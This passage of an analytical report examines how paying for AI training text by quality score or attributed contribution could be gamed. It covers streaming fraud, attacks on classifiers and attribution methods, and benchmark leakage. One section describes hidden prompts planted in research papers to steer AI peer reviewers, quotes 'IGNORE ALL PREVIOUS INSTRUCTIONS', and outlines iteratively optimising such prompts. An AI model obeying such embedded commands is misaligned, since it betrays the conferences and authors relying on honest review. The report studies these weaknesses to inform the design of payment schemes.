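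Michael Smith, of North Carolina, collected more than $8 million by using AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and running up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time to play them (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). Music Business Worldwide quotes his estimate that the operation could generate 661,440 plays a day at its peak, worth over $1.2 million a year (about half a cent per play).

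Smith needed many songs with a few plays each to hide the bots. Prosecutors said a streaming service would notice an abnormal number of plays for one song, according to The Washington Times (2026). Spread over 200,000 songs, 661,440 plays a day is about three per song. Before generative AI, getting that many songs would have been the hard part.

The organisation that collects some streaming royalties in the United States says it noticed the fraud early and challenged Smith. Prosecutors did not charge him until 2024. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) announced his sentence that October. He also has to give up $8 million.

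Figures from the streaming service Deezer give an idea of how common this has become. In August 2025, Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of all uploads (Michigan Public, 2025). By that November, it was receiving over 50,000 a day, or 34% of uploads (Deezer, 2025). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts the number at nearly 90,000 a day in October 2026, about three times the August 2025 figure and more than half of all uploads on peak days.

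AI tracks account for 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Together, these figures imply that genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all plays, though they cover different periods.

Deezer causes some of this lack of interest by keeping tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations. People do listen to AI music elsewhere, knowingly or not. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track in their playlists. Many of the 90,000 daily uploads are probably just songs that nobody found, rather than attempts at fraud.

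Deezer has responded to the fraud by excluding plays from the royalty pot when it detects manipulation. Since July 2026 it has also been removing AI tracks that fraudsters used or that nobody has played for six months. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer reports that its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells. According to Michigan Public, Deezer's researchers have acknowledged that the detector recognises only the output of certain music generators, so people can evade it by using a different one.

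None of this has reduced the number of uploads. Uploading a track costs very little and some services check less carefully than Deezer, so a fraudster who earns nothing on Deezer can still profit by sending the same track to every service.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

Scientists have gamed automatic scorers too. Some researchers who review conference papers now hand the job to a chatbot. *Publish to Perish* (2025) recounts that in June 2025, people discovered hidden text addressed to an AI reviewer in several papers on a public preprint server. Authors can hide such text by printing it in white on a white background, a trick that web page owners once used on early search engines.

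*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) cites a count of 18 papers with four kinds of hidden prompt. Most of the prompts were crude. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists ten that only demanded a positive review, most of them beginning "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". Three told the model to recommend acceptance for the paper's "exceptional novelty". Others specified which strengths the review should discuss.

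No one was paid, but an accepted paper can help someone get a job or a grant, and adding a line of white text takes a minute. Given that, 18 papers is a small number, though it includes only those that somebody found. Authors may have hidden the text better in other papers or put it only in versions they sent privately to a conference. Even so, most authors seem not to have tried it. Researchers sign their papers and can lose their reputations over them, unlike someone with 300 anonymous npm accounts.

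ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, declared in July 2025 that hiding a prompt in a paper to win a favourable review is scientific misconduct. Its rules already barred reviewers from using a language model to write their reviews, so the prompts should have had no effect if reviewers followed them.

*Give a Positive Review Only* describes an attack that raises scores more reliably than a one-line command. An author inserts a prompt into their paper, gets a review from a substitute AI reviewer and has another model improve the prompt, repeating this until the rating reaches 10 out of 10. The author only needs access to a reviewer that behaves similarly to the real one. A publisher could practise on FineWeb-Edu's public classifier in the same way before submitting pages to a company whose filter is secret.

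Hidden commands would be less useful against a pretraining filter. DCLM's classifier averages word vectors and can't follow instructions. A language model that labels training examples for a classifier can follow them, but it is given only a small sample of the web, so most pages with hidden commands would never reach it.

### Rewriting pages for AI answers

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the closest of these practices to writing for a quality classifier, because it changes the text itself. It began as an academic experiment. In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues gave a language model the top five search results for a question and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a model rewrite one of the five pages and measured how much of the new answer cited that page, giving more weight to text near its beginning.

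"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine ways of rewriting web pages on a set of 10,000 questions. Adding quotations, statistics and references to sources worked best, increasing a page's visibility in AI-generated answers by up to about 40%. Stuffing a page with search keywords, an old SEO tactic, didn't help.

These results are partly encouraging, because readers might also prefer a puncture guide that quotes a mechanic and gives the right tyre pressure. But the experiment measured visibility, not accuracy. If an invented statistic attracts as many citations as a real one, writers can get the same visibility with less work by inventing it.

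The 40% figure an agency might quote to a client measures the change in one page's share of an answer, in an experiment where the other four pages stayed the same. It doesn't measure visitors or sales. An agency's own success stories are even harder to interpret, because a client's citations can rise when the chatbot changes, a competitor's site goes down or the agency does ordinary SEO at the same time.

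*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) later reported much less favourable results. It tested such techniques on question answering and product recommendations, and varied how many competitors used them. Most of the techniques did little, and they frequently made a page's position worse. Moving a page higher in the list of sources given to the model, which is what ordinary SEO tries to do, helped far more. Any gains from the techniques shrank as more competitors used them.

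That last result depends on the limited number of citations in an answer. Pages compete for them, so adding statistics gives no page an advantage if every page does it. A pretraining filter with a percentile threshold would also make pages compete, because it keeps only a set share of them. With a fixed score threshold, pages wouldn't compete, and a trick that raised one page's score would keep working however many people copied it.

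The two studies' results also conflict on whether the basic techniques work at all, so there is reason to doubt anyone who claims to know how to write for AI systems in general. The effect of a rewrite seems to vary with the task, the model and the competing pages, whereas a pretraining classifier's score for a page wouldn't.

### Who does the gaming

Most of the people who flooded the scheme on npm were not the ones it was meant to pay. Wyss and colleagues found only seven registered packages with more than 100,000 downloads a week. All the likely spam came from 5,442 accounts, which had published about 38 packages each, compared with two each for the accounts behind legitimate packages. Many of the spam accounts probably belonged to the same people, since one cluster of 157 accounts had published 38,064 packages. Smith, too, was one person using thousands of accounts.

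If an AI company paid for text by its score, people who publish nothing now might be a bigger problem than newspapers padding their articles, because these new writers would have no readers or reputation to lose.

Text would also be easier to fake than plays or dependencies in one respect, because a quality classifier scores only the page. Smith had to build a fake audience, and the npm spammers had to build fake users for their packages. An npm package could be empty and still count, while a page would have to read like an explanation, but a language model can write one for a fraction of a cent.

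These cases can't show how often scoring schemes fail, because schemes that work well attract less press and research than those that go wrong. Several of the organisations doing the counting also sell protection against the problem. AWS and Phylum sell security tools, and Deezer licenses its detector.

One comparison within tea is less affected by this. The same scheme covered several registries, and in 2024 Phylum counted 13,375 registered packages on npm, 301 on the Ruby registry, 238 on the Python one and 141 on the Rust one. The spam problem appeared to be confined to npm. The reward was the same on all four registries, so something else made the difference, perhaps how easily a script could publish packages or where the first spammers happened to start.

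## How easily can a pretraining quality filter be fooled?

No one is known to have gamed a pretraining filter for money, but researchers have tested how a page's score changes when its style changes and its content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to change only the presentation and not the information. They then scored both versions from 0 to 5 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with the two that NVIDIA trained the same way for Nemotron-CC. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average.

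| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages that rose past the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, grades from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, grades from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier let in about 7% of the rewritten pages according to the paper's abstract, and 6% according to its main text. Either figure is large compared with the small share of pages the filter normally accepts. FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so letting in another 6% of the pages would make the accepted set roughly two thirds larger, if those pages were of average length. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers compared. At a stricter threshold of 4, the classifier still let in about 1% of the rewritten pages.

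The rewriting was also cheap, at 1.7 cents a point, based on an average gain of 0.3 points and the earlier assumption of half a cent for a 1,000-token page. In the earlier example, no threshold worked against a 50-cent payment once a point cost as little as 10 cents. But that example assumed that a producer could keep buying points at the same price. Here, most pages stayed below 3, and rewriting them as Wikipedia articles a second time would probably add little.

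Some of the pages that crossed the threshold may have deserved to, because a rewrite that removes an advert or puts the steps of a puncture repair in order improves the page even if the facts stay the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train a model on the rewritten pages to test this, and they acknowledge that the rewriting must have introduced some errors.

The researchers compared the Llama grades behind the classifier with human ones. Master's students graded 100 pages, three students to a page, using the instructions that Penedo and colleagues had given Llama. Their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked the pages from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages may be smaller. A gap of the same size on every page would be harmless, because a developer could raise the threshold. It would be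 a problem if Llama overrated some styles more than others, and training the small classifier on more of Llama's grades would then only make it copy the mistake more accurately.

A publisher could save money by improving only the top of a page. All three classifiers read at most the first 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so the rest of a long page doesn't affect its score. A developer could prevent this by scoring several passages from each page and averaging the results, as *It's All Training* (2026) did when comparing six corpora, but that takes more computation.

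### Unlike the rest of the web

It is natural to assume that a classifier like DCLM's, which learned to tell reference documents from ordinary web pages, picks the pages most like the reference documents. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this isn't quite right. If a classifier of this kind were as accurate as possible, its score for a page *x* would be

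*s*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / (*R*(*x*) + *W*(*x*))

where *R*(*x*) is how common that kind of page is among the reference documents and *W*(*x*) is how common it is on the web. A page can therefore score highly by being rare on the web as well as by being typical of the reference documents.

Suppose that histories of the bicycle tyre make up 8 in every 1,000 reference documents and 4 in every 1,000 web pages. A history then scores 8/(8 + 4), or 0.67. Simple explanations of why tyres go flat overnight make up 3 in 1,000 reference documents and 0.5 in 1,000 web pages, so they score 3/(3 + 0.5), or 0.86. The explanations score higher because they are much rarer on the web, even though the histories are more common in the reference set.

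Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, using several reference collections in turn. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on a set of school science questions, but it didn't reliably make them better at predicting the reference documents. With most collections, prediction improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. With two of them, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

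To find out why, the researchers scored the reference documents themselves and divided them into tenths. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The filter was in effect discarding the reference documents that looked like ordinary web pages, and those that remained were closer to the science questions. This can make filtered web text better for benchmarks than the text it is meant to imitate. In one experiment, the researchers built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web pages selected using it as the reference reached 53.8%.

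Under this formula, paying for a kind of page can lower its score when the classifier is retrained. Suppose that payment makes simple explanations of flat tyres ten times as common on the web, and the developer retrains the classifier with the same reference documents. The score of such a page falls from 0.86 to 0.38, whether its author was gaming the classifier or had written it years before. Retraining would therefore limit the reward for imitation, but it would also penalise people who already wrote that way. Retraining FineWeb-Edu's classifier wouldn't have this effect, because it learns from grades for individual pages, which don't depend on how common each kind of page is.

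Classifiers trained on reference collections can also learn to score text on features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca, a collection of AI-written answers, has shorter documents than the web corpus, and the classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues trained on it treated shortness as a sign of quality. Removing the longest documents from OpenOrca didn't fix this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also chose shorter web pages for the comparison. If a developer paid by the page and hadn't noticed the bias, a publisher could profit by splitting one puncture guide into five pages.

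*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar problem in a classifier built to DCLM's recipe. Its bad examples were ordinary web pages, which included plenty of well-written text, so the classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other writing that isn't in question-and-answer form as poor. A newspaper might then raise its score by rewriting a report on a council meeting as questions and answers, without adding any information.

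Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure quality in a more general sense. They reasoned that if one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on it can do better even at predicting the dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They mostly saw this pattern when they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens of some documents, but not when they ranked pages by classifier score. By this measure, pages with middling scores were better than the top 5%.

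Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters are valuable mainly for removing bad text, and less for finding the very best. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Su and colleagues, whose top bucket gave much better benchmark scores than the rest. The two tests measured different things, and the models that Nait Saada and colleagues trained had at most 1.3 billion parameters. But a developer who paid more for each extra point at the top of the scale might be paying mostly for text that resembles benchmarks.

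### Exam questions

The easiest way to make text resemble a benchmark is to copy one. In *GAPERON*, a paper on a set of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested how four classifiers score copied benchmark questions. They took 35 questions from three benchmarks and turned each into a short document with its reference solution. They then mixed these documents with 99,965 web pages and had the classifiers rank all 100,000.

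DCLM's classifier put every question from two of the benchmarks, MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked benchmark questions highly. Gaperon's own classifier, trained on grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not rank them especially high. The sample was small, at 35 questions, but the result is consistent with DCLM's use of question-and-answer examples in training and FineWeb-Edu's emphasis on schoolwork.

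If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, any leaked question that survives the filter becomes about 20 times as common in the training text. Godey and colleagues estimate that the training data for OLMo 2, which was selected with DCLM's filter, contains exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions, compared with 1% for its predecessor's data. Some of these matches are accidental, because a few questions consist of stock phrases. The two datasets also differ in ways other than the filter.

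Paying for text by its DCLM score would therefore reward people for publishing exam questions with worked answers. Many would be written in good faith and would be useful, since a model can learn arithmetic from worked problems. But the cheapest way to produce them would be to copy or lightly reword questions that are already online, including benchmark questions.

This form of gaming would be especially hard to notice, because developers mostly judge their filters by training models and testing them on benchmarks. If publishers flooded the web with reworded MMLU questions, the filter would let them in, the model's MMLU score would rise, and the developer might conclude that the payments were working. When Godey and colleagues deliberately trained some of their models on benchmark test questions, the models' benchmark results became competitive, including on some benchmarks that the researchers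 had left out, but the general quality of their writing fell somewhat.

### Text written by AI

If classifiers preferred AI-written text regardless of its content, a payment scheme would favor whoever could generate the most of it. The evidence for this preference is weak. *It's All Training* used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 100 English documents from each of six corpora. SYNTH, which is entirely AI-written, scored highest. Ordinary FineWeb pages averaged 1.21, almost the same as in the Wikipedia experiment.

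That comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote a document from the effect of what it is about. SYNTH consists of questions, reasoning and answers, whereas FineWeb includes shop pages and football reports. A human-written textbook would probably score higher than FineWeb too.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, made a better-matched comparison, though the text was much less educational. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and had 35 language models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into longer documents and ran them through a filtering pipeline modelled on two real ones. Human and AI comments received similar scores for educational value. On a separate quality classifier, AI comments clustered in the middle tier, while human comments were more spread out.

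The pipeline kept the most text from human commenters and from a mixture of models that each received a different theme to write about. It kept comments from a single model less often. Since the pipeline removes text that is too similar to other text, anyone generating pages in bulk would do better with several models and varied prompts. The extra cost would be small and wouldn't stop them.

These results suggest that the classifiers give higher scores to text with an explanatory style and an educational subject, whoever wrote it. Language models have an advantage mainly because they can produce that style on any subject at almost no cost.

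### Deliberate attacks

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a model rewrite pages without giving it any scores. A publisher could download a classifier and test each draft on it, but there seems to be no published attack that does this against either of the 2024 classifiers.

DCLM's classifier ought to be the easier target, because each word or pair of neighbouring words makes a fixed contribution to a simple formula:

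score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−average contribution))

The threshold is also low. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) gives DCLM's cutoff as 0.018, which corresponds to an average contribution of about −4. A page can pass even if the classifier rates it as far more likely to be ordinary web text than a reference document.

Suppose the words of a 500-word puncture guide contribute −5.3 on average. The guide then scores 0.005 and fails. If its owner can find words that contribute +5 each, adding 73 of them raises the average to −4 and the guide passes. (The contributions are invented, and the example ignores word pairs.) The added words could sit in one paragraph at the bottom and wouldn't need to make much sense, because the classifier ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs.

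FineWeb-Edu's classifier is harder to analyse by hand because its embedding model takes the whole passage into account. But attacks on similar models suggest that software could find its weak points. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked four toxic-comment classifiers, each about the same size as FineWeb-Edu's. Their method uses the classifier's internal numbers to find which words to replace. For example, changing "observations" to "terms" in an insult made one classifier pass it.

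The classifiers' accuracy was 78% to 86% on normal comments and almost zero on attacked ones, but the near-zero figure seems to cover only the attacks that worked. The method succeeded on 33% to 69% of the comments, depending on the classifier and the dataset. This is indirect evidence about quality filters. Getting an insult just past the threshold for acceptable may be easier than raising a page's quality score from 1 to 3. But the attack had to keep each comment's meaning, while a publisher can change as much of a page as it likes.

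The mechanical rules used alongside quality classifiers are easier to satisfy. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap AI companies' crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of every paragraph raised the share of this text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. They also collected code from a service that deliberately serves faulty examples. Two thirds of the samples they checked by hand contained errors, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public code filter, compared with 95.0% of real code.

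### Whether the rewritten text is any good

Rewriting that raises a text's score harms a developer only if it doesn't also make the text more useful for training. The Wikipedia-style paraphrases that Su and colleagues made of low-tier pages, for example, improved their models. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) found that filtering computer code by a language model's scores improved results by less than one point over a simpler filter. Having a model rewrite the code for clarity and correctness improved results much more, and took 22% more computation than scoring it.

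Yu and Xiong's experiment is the most informative because they trained a model specifically to raise a quality score, then tested how useful its rewrites were as training data. The model wrote several versions of each web page, and DataMan, a language model that grades text on 13 criteria, scored them. Each version's reward depended on its DataMan score and on whether it kept the page's meaning and layout without becoming much longer. Reinforcement learning then made versions with higher rewards more likely. Yu and Xiong ran the rewritten pages through DCLM's classifier, kept the best, and trained new language models on an equal mix of these and the best original pages.

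After a model trained against DataMan's grades rewrote the pages, the share with the top grade rose from 20% to 60%. The same model without that training raised it only to 25%. Scores from DCLM's classifier also rose, although the model had never trained against it. The cutoff for the top tenth of pages by that classifier was 0.018 for the originals and more than 0.2 for the rewrites. The cutoff was no higher than about 0.03 for any other rewriting method in the comparison, including one that imitated Wikipedia.

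The faithful rewrites also made better training data. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the smallest models averaged 18.9 across 22 benchmarks when trained only on original pages and 21.7 with the rewrites. The largest models, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 35.4 without the rewrites and up to 36.7 with them.

Yu and Xiong then removed the rewards for faithfulness, so that the rewriting model was rewarded only for a higher grade. DataMan's grades rose sharply, while the rewrites drifted away from the originals in meaning, layout and length. The smallest models now averaged 19.5, so about four fifths of the benefit had disappeared. A publisher paid only by the score would have the same incentive to game the filter. Even so, models trained on the rewrites did no worse than those trained on the original pages, so a developer paying by the grade would have got a small improvement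 for the price of a large one.

The Wikipedia-style rewrites did worse as the models grew. They raised the average slightly for the smallest models, lowered it slightly for the middle size, and lowered it from 35.4 to 34.0 for the largest. This conflicts with Su and colleagues' result, though they used a different rewriting model and rewrote only their lowest-tier pages. Wikipedia style may improve badly written pages but make good ones worse. If so, a publisher who restyled everything would raise the scores of all its pages while improving only the worst ones.

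### The missing experiment

The 6% or 7% of pages that crossed the threshold in the Wikipedia test is probably a minimum, because the model rewrote each page only once and wasn't trying to raise its score. Yu and Xiong's results suggest that trying to raise a score makes a large difference. In one test, however, revising planted comments repeatedly didn't help more of them survive. The Wikipedia figure also doesn't measure damage, because nobody knows how many of those pages had become more useful.

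No one seems to have tested whether, for text, the cycle described earlier would settle down or continue over several rounds of revising and retraining. Yu and Xiong trained against one grader and filtered with another, but never retrained either.

An experiment could use rewriting models in place of publishers. The researchers would reward some models only for the classifier's score and others for faithfulness to the original pages as well. After each round, they would retrain the classifier, train a new language model on the text that passed, and compare it with one trained on the original pages. They would need tests that look nothing like exam questions, because otherwise a corpus full of reworded MMLU questions could look like a success. Yu and Xiong's smallest models had 400 million parameters and trained on 28.8 billion tokens, so a well-funded university group could probably afford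 several rounds. If scores kept rising while the language models stopped improving, a developer who paid by score would be paying for text that games the classifier.

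## Would paying for measured contribution to the model be harder to game?

An alternative to paying for a text's score is to pay for how much the text improves the model. If a publisher were paid this way for its puncture guide, adding explanatory phrases would earn it nothing unless they helped the model. Parallel's Index and Google's pilot are also meant to pay for contribution, but only to a particular answer, which draws on a handful of retrieved pages. A model learns from billions of pages, so measuring one page's contribution is much harder.

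### Three ways to measure contribution

The simplest measure is leave-one-out value, *V*(all documents) − *V*(all documents except *i*), where *V* is the trained model's performance and *i* is the document being valued. This is the same subtraction as the proxy gain in Xu and colleagues' pricing formula, applied to a single document.

A page that only repeats others is worth almost nothing by this measure, however well written it is. That would discourage people from publishing another guide to patching a tube when many already exist. But if someone copies a good guide, the original and the copy both become worthless, since removing either one alone would not make the model worse. A competitor could eliminate a publisher's payment by republishing its work.

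Calculating each document's contribution exactly means retraining the model without it, which would take 9.7 billion runs for Olmo 3's deduplicated corpus. One run per document still wouldn't be enough, because two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the effect of removing a document across the random variation in training, so each comparison needs several runs.

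The Shapley value deals better with copies, because identical guides share the credit. Its full formula is

*φ*(*i*) = sum over every group *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors and |*S*| is the number in the group. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* when the contributors line up in random order. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) notes that leave-one-out pays less than Shapley when contributions overlap and more when they depend on each other.

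Twenty publishers can form about a million groups, and the exact formula requires training a model on each. Researchers usually sample some of the groups instead, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) still calls the repeated retraining infeasible for even moderately sized models.

Influence functions avoid retraining by using calculus. A gradient lists how the model's error on a text would change if each of the model's internal numbers increased slightly. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient for training document *z*, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient for test example *t*, then

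influence of *z* on *t* = *g*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

where *H*, called the Hessian, records how the gradients themselves change as the model's numbers do. A positive value means that training on the document reduced the error on the test example. The formula assumes that the training error has a single lowest point, as Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, explain. That holds for some simple models but not for a large language model, so there the result is only an approximation.

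Measuring contribution also takes a lot of computation. One document's gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, and the Hessian contains the square of that. Methods such as TRAK and LoGra reduce the work by compressing the gradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using only four GPUs, but each run scored 512 passages of 512 tokens. The filtered general English text for Beam is about 26 million times as long as the text scored in each run.

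*TiKMiX* (2025) calls calculating each document's contribution prohibitive in large-scale pretraining, and scores whole groups of documents instead. But Matlin and colleagues warn that a broad group can hide effects that cancel out, and that adding up documents' scores doesn't give the group's effect. Paying by group would also give careful and careless writers on the same site the same rate.

Paying for text by its contribution to each of the finished model's answers would require extra computation for every query. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) argues that calculating even one gradient per query would be prohibitive for large generative models. It proposes doing most of the computation during training, so that each query needs only two extra runs of the model, without gradients.

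### How good the estimates are

*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data under controlled conditions. The documents the functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for.

Matlin and colleagues describe a test that matters more for payment because it removed the documents. Researchers traced toxic output from a 160-million-parameter language model back to its training data by scoring each document. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Harmless documents had also scored high if they happened to contain an odd token or share common words with the test prompts. Scoring individual tokens worked much better, but payments based on the document scores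 would often have gone to the wrong people.

Even a perfect measure would only show what text contributed to past models. A hundred guides to fixing punctures may have been enough for the last model, in which case another hundred would add very little. Matlin and colleagues make this point about choosing training data, and it also applies to writers who use last year's payments to decide what to write.

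### Contributors who alter their data

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a contributor could increase its payment by altering its data slightly. In the paper's scheme, the developer periodically buys new data and trains a new model. For each test example, it then pays a fixed amount to the contributors of the 100 most influential training examples. The rest earn nothing because estimates of their influence are too unreliable. In most of the image experiments, the attacker supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images and started with about 1% of the money.

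The researchers designed two attacks. In the Shadow Attack, the attacker knows what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains its model, but can't see the data or the model. The attacker trains imitation models and adjusts its own images until they receive more credit when measured on those models. In the Outlier Attack, the attacker only needs to query the developer's previous model. It makes small changes to its images that leave that model less confident of the right answer, and expects most of the training data to stay the same in the next round.

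| Data | Model | Measure | Payment after Shadow Attack | Payment after Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Logistic regression | Influence function | 4.6 times | 6.4 times |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | TRAK | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| Digits (handwritten digits) | Small neural network | Shapley value | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters | TRAK | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |
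| Shakespeare | NanoGPT, a small language model | TRAK | Not tested | 2.6 times |

Random changes of the same size had much less effect. In the Shakespeare experiment, the most relevant one here, the attacker altered 20 passages with software that replaces words to confuse a model. The attacker's share of the money rose from 0.35% to 0.92%.

The Outlier Attack works because text that a model predicts badly produces a large gradient, which tends to mean a high influence score. A publisher could therefore earn more from a guide to fixing punctures by wording it oddly. This is almost the opposite of gaming DCLM's classifier, where a publisher profits by making a page sound like a typical chatbot answer.

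Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, found a similar weakness in another measure of value:

memorisation score = chance of a right answer after training with the example − chance after training without it

Some researchers consider examples with high scores especially valuable, because a model can't learn them from anything else. Do and colleagues treated each image as a grid of numbers and replaced it with its pseudoinverse, the result of a standard operation on such grids. Their attacker doesn't need to know how the buyer scores data or what other sellers supply. When they altered ten MNIST images, their average score rose from about 0.01 to about 0.63 on one of the networks tested. The gain fell to 0.20 when they altered a thousand. A small experiment on news articles suggested that such attacks can also work on text.

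The altered images look unnatural, so a person would probably reject them, but nobody can check a web-sized dataset by hand. Equivalent text could look normal. A model can complete an invented part number for a bicycle valve only if it was trained on the page containing it. A real but obscure part number could get the same score, so this measure can't separate rare knowledge from fabrication.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied ten participants who jointly train an image model without sharing their data. The participant with the lowest measured contribution added synthetic images of kinds it lacked. In the best case for the attacker, this moved it from tenth place to second and raised its share of the credit from 5.5% to 16.8%. The two attacks by Wang and colleagues were less effective in this setting.

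Some of that gain may have been deserved. In one experiment, the joint model's accuracy rose from 70% to 77% when the participant added its synthetic images, although in another it fell from 64% to 60%. Filling a gap in the data can be a real contribution, so it seems too harsh to call all of the gain the result of an attack.

### Developers who alter their models

The company that pays also has a motive to game the measure. Yadav and colleagues showed that whoever trains a model can choose which data looks important. They adjusted simple image classifiers until a randomly chosen training image became the most influential. This worked for 64% to 88% of the images they tried, depending on the dataset, and lowered accuracy by no more than three percentage points. A developer could use the same trick to direct money to a seller that it owned.

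Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, tested whether a developer could cut its payments to writers without touching their data or knowing which measure an independent auditor would use. They trained a language model with 11 million parameters on 20 popular old books, treating 15 as books the developer had to pay for and the other five as free. At first, the 15 books received 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on those 15 books while making it partly unlearn the free ones. This cut the 15 books' share by 62.5%, to 26 cents, when measured with TRAK, and by 16.7%, to 60 cents, when measured with LoGra.

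This is another effect of the outlier weakness. The model now predicted the 15 books relatively well and the free books badly, so the free books had larger gradients and got more of the credit. Under a measure with this flaw, writers can earn less because the model has learned their work thoroughly.

The model's writing still resembled the books, according to an AI judge, but its accuracy at predicting held-out text from them fell from 68% to 48%. No company would accept that much damage to save on royalties. A gentler version cut the payments by 36% and left accuracy at 58%. Further training on the 15 books alone, which a developer might do for ordinary reasons, cut payments by 9% and left accuracy at about 60%. Keating and colleagues have yet to publish results for a large model, so it's unclear whether one would lose as much accuracy.

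### One seller with several accounts

A contributor can also raise its payment by splitting the same data between two accounts. Suppose one provider has a table of valve codes and another has a table showing which pump fits each code. Each table is useless alone, but together they are worth $12 to a developer. Under the Shapley value, each provider gets $6. The first provider then splits its table between two accounts, with the letters of each code in one and the digits in the other. All three parts are now necessary, so each account gets $4. The provider that split its table now gets $8 in total, although the data is worth no more to the developer than before.

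*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an example like this to prove that no payment rule can both give every account exactly its Shapley value and stop people from profiting by splitting into several accounts. In the example, a provider with *k* accounts receives a share of *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 91% for ten accounts.

Few web pages depend on each other as completely as those two tables. Overlap is more common, but it causes the same problem. If two publishers have identical guides worth 6 cents in total, each earns 3 cents. If one republishes its guide under another name, the three copies earn 2 cents each, and that publisher gets 4 cents.

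Other formulas have different weaknesses. The Banzhaf value gives every possible group equal weight. A provider that splits its table between two accounts still gets $6 in total under this formula, but the other provider's payment drops from $6 to $3, and nobody receives the remaining $3. If the developer scales the payments up to total $12, the provider with two accounts gets $8.

Burnat and Davidson propose paying by group of similar submissions instead of by account. The developer groups submissions that appear to be copies or variants of each other, keeps one representative of each group, calculates the group's value, and then divides the money within the group. They tested this in a simulated market with eight sellers. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a seller that duplicated some of its data and spread everything across several accounts received 1.74 times its honest payment. Under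 the proposed method, it received 0.96 times its honest payment.

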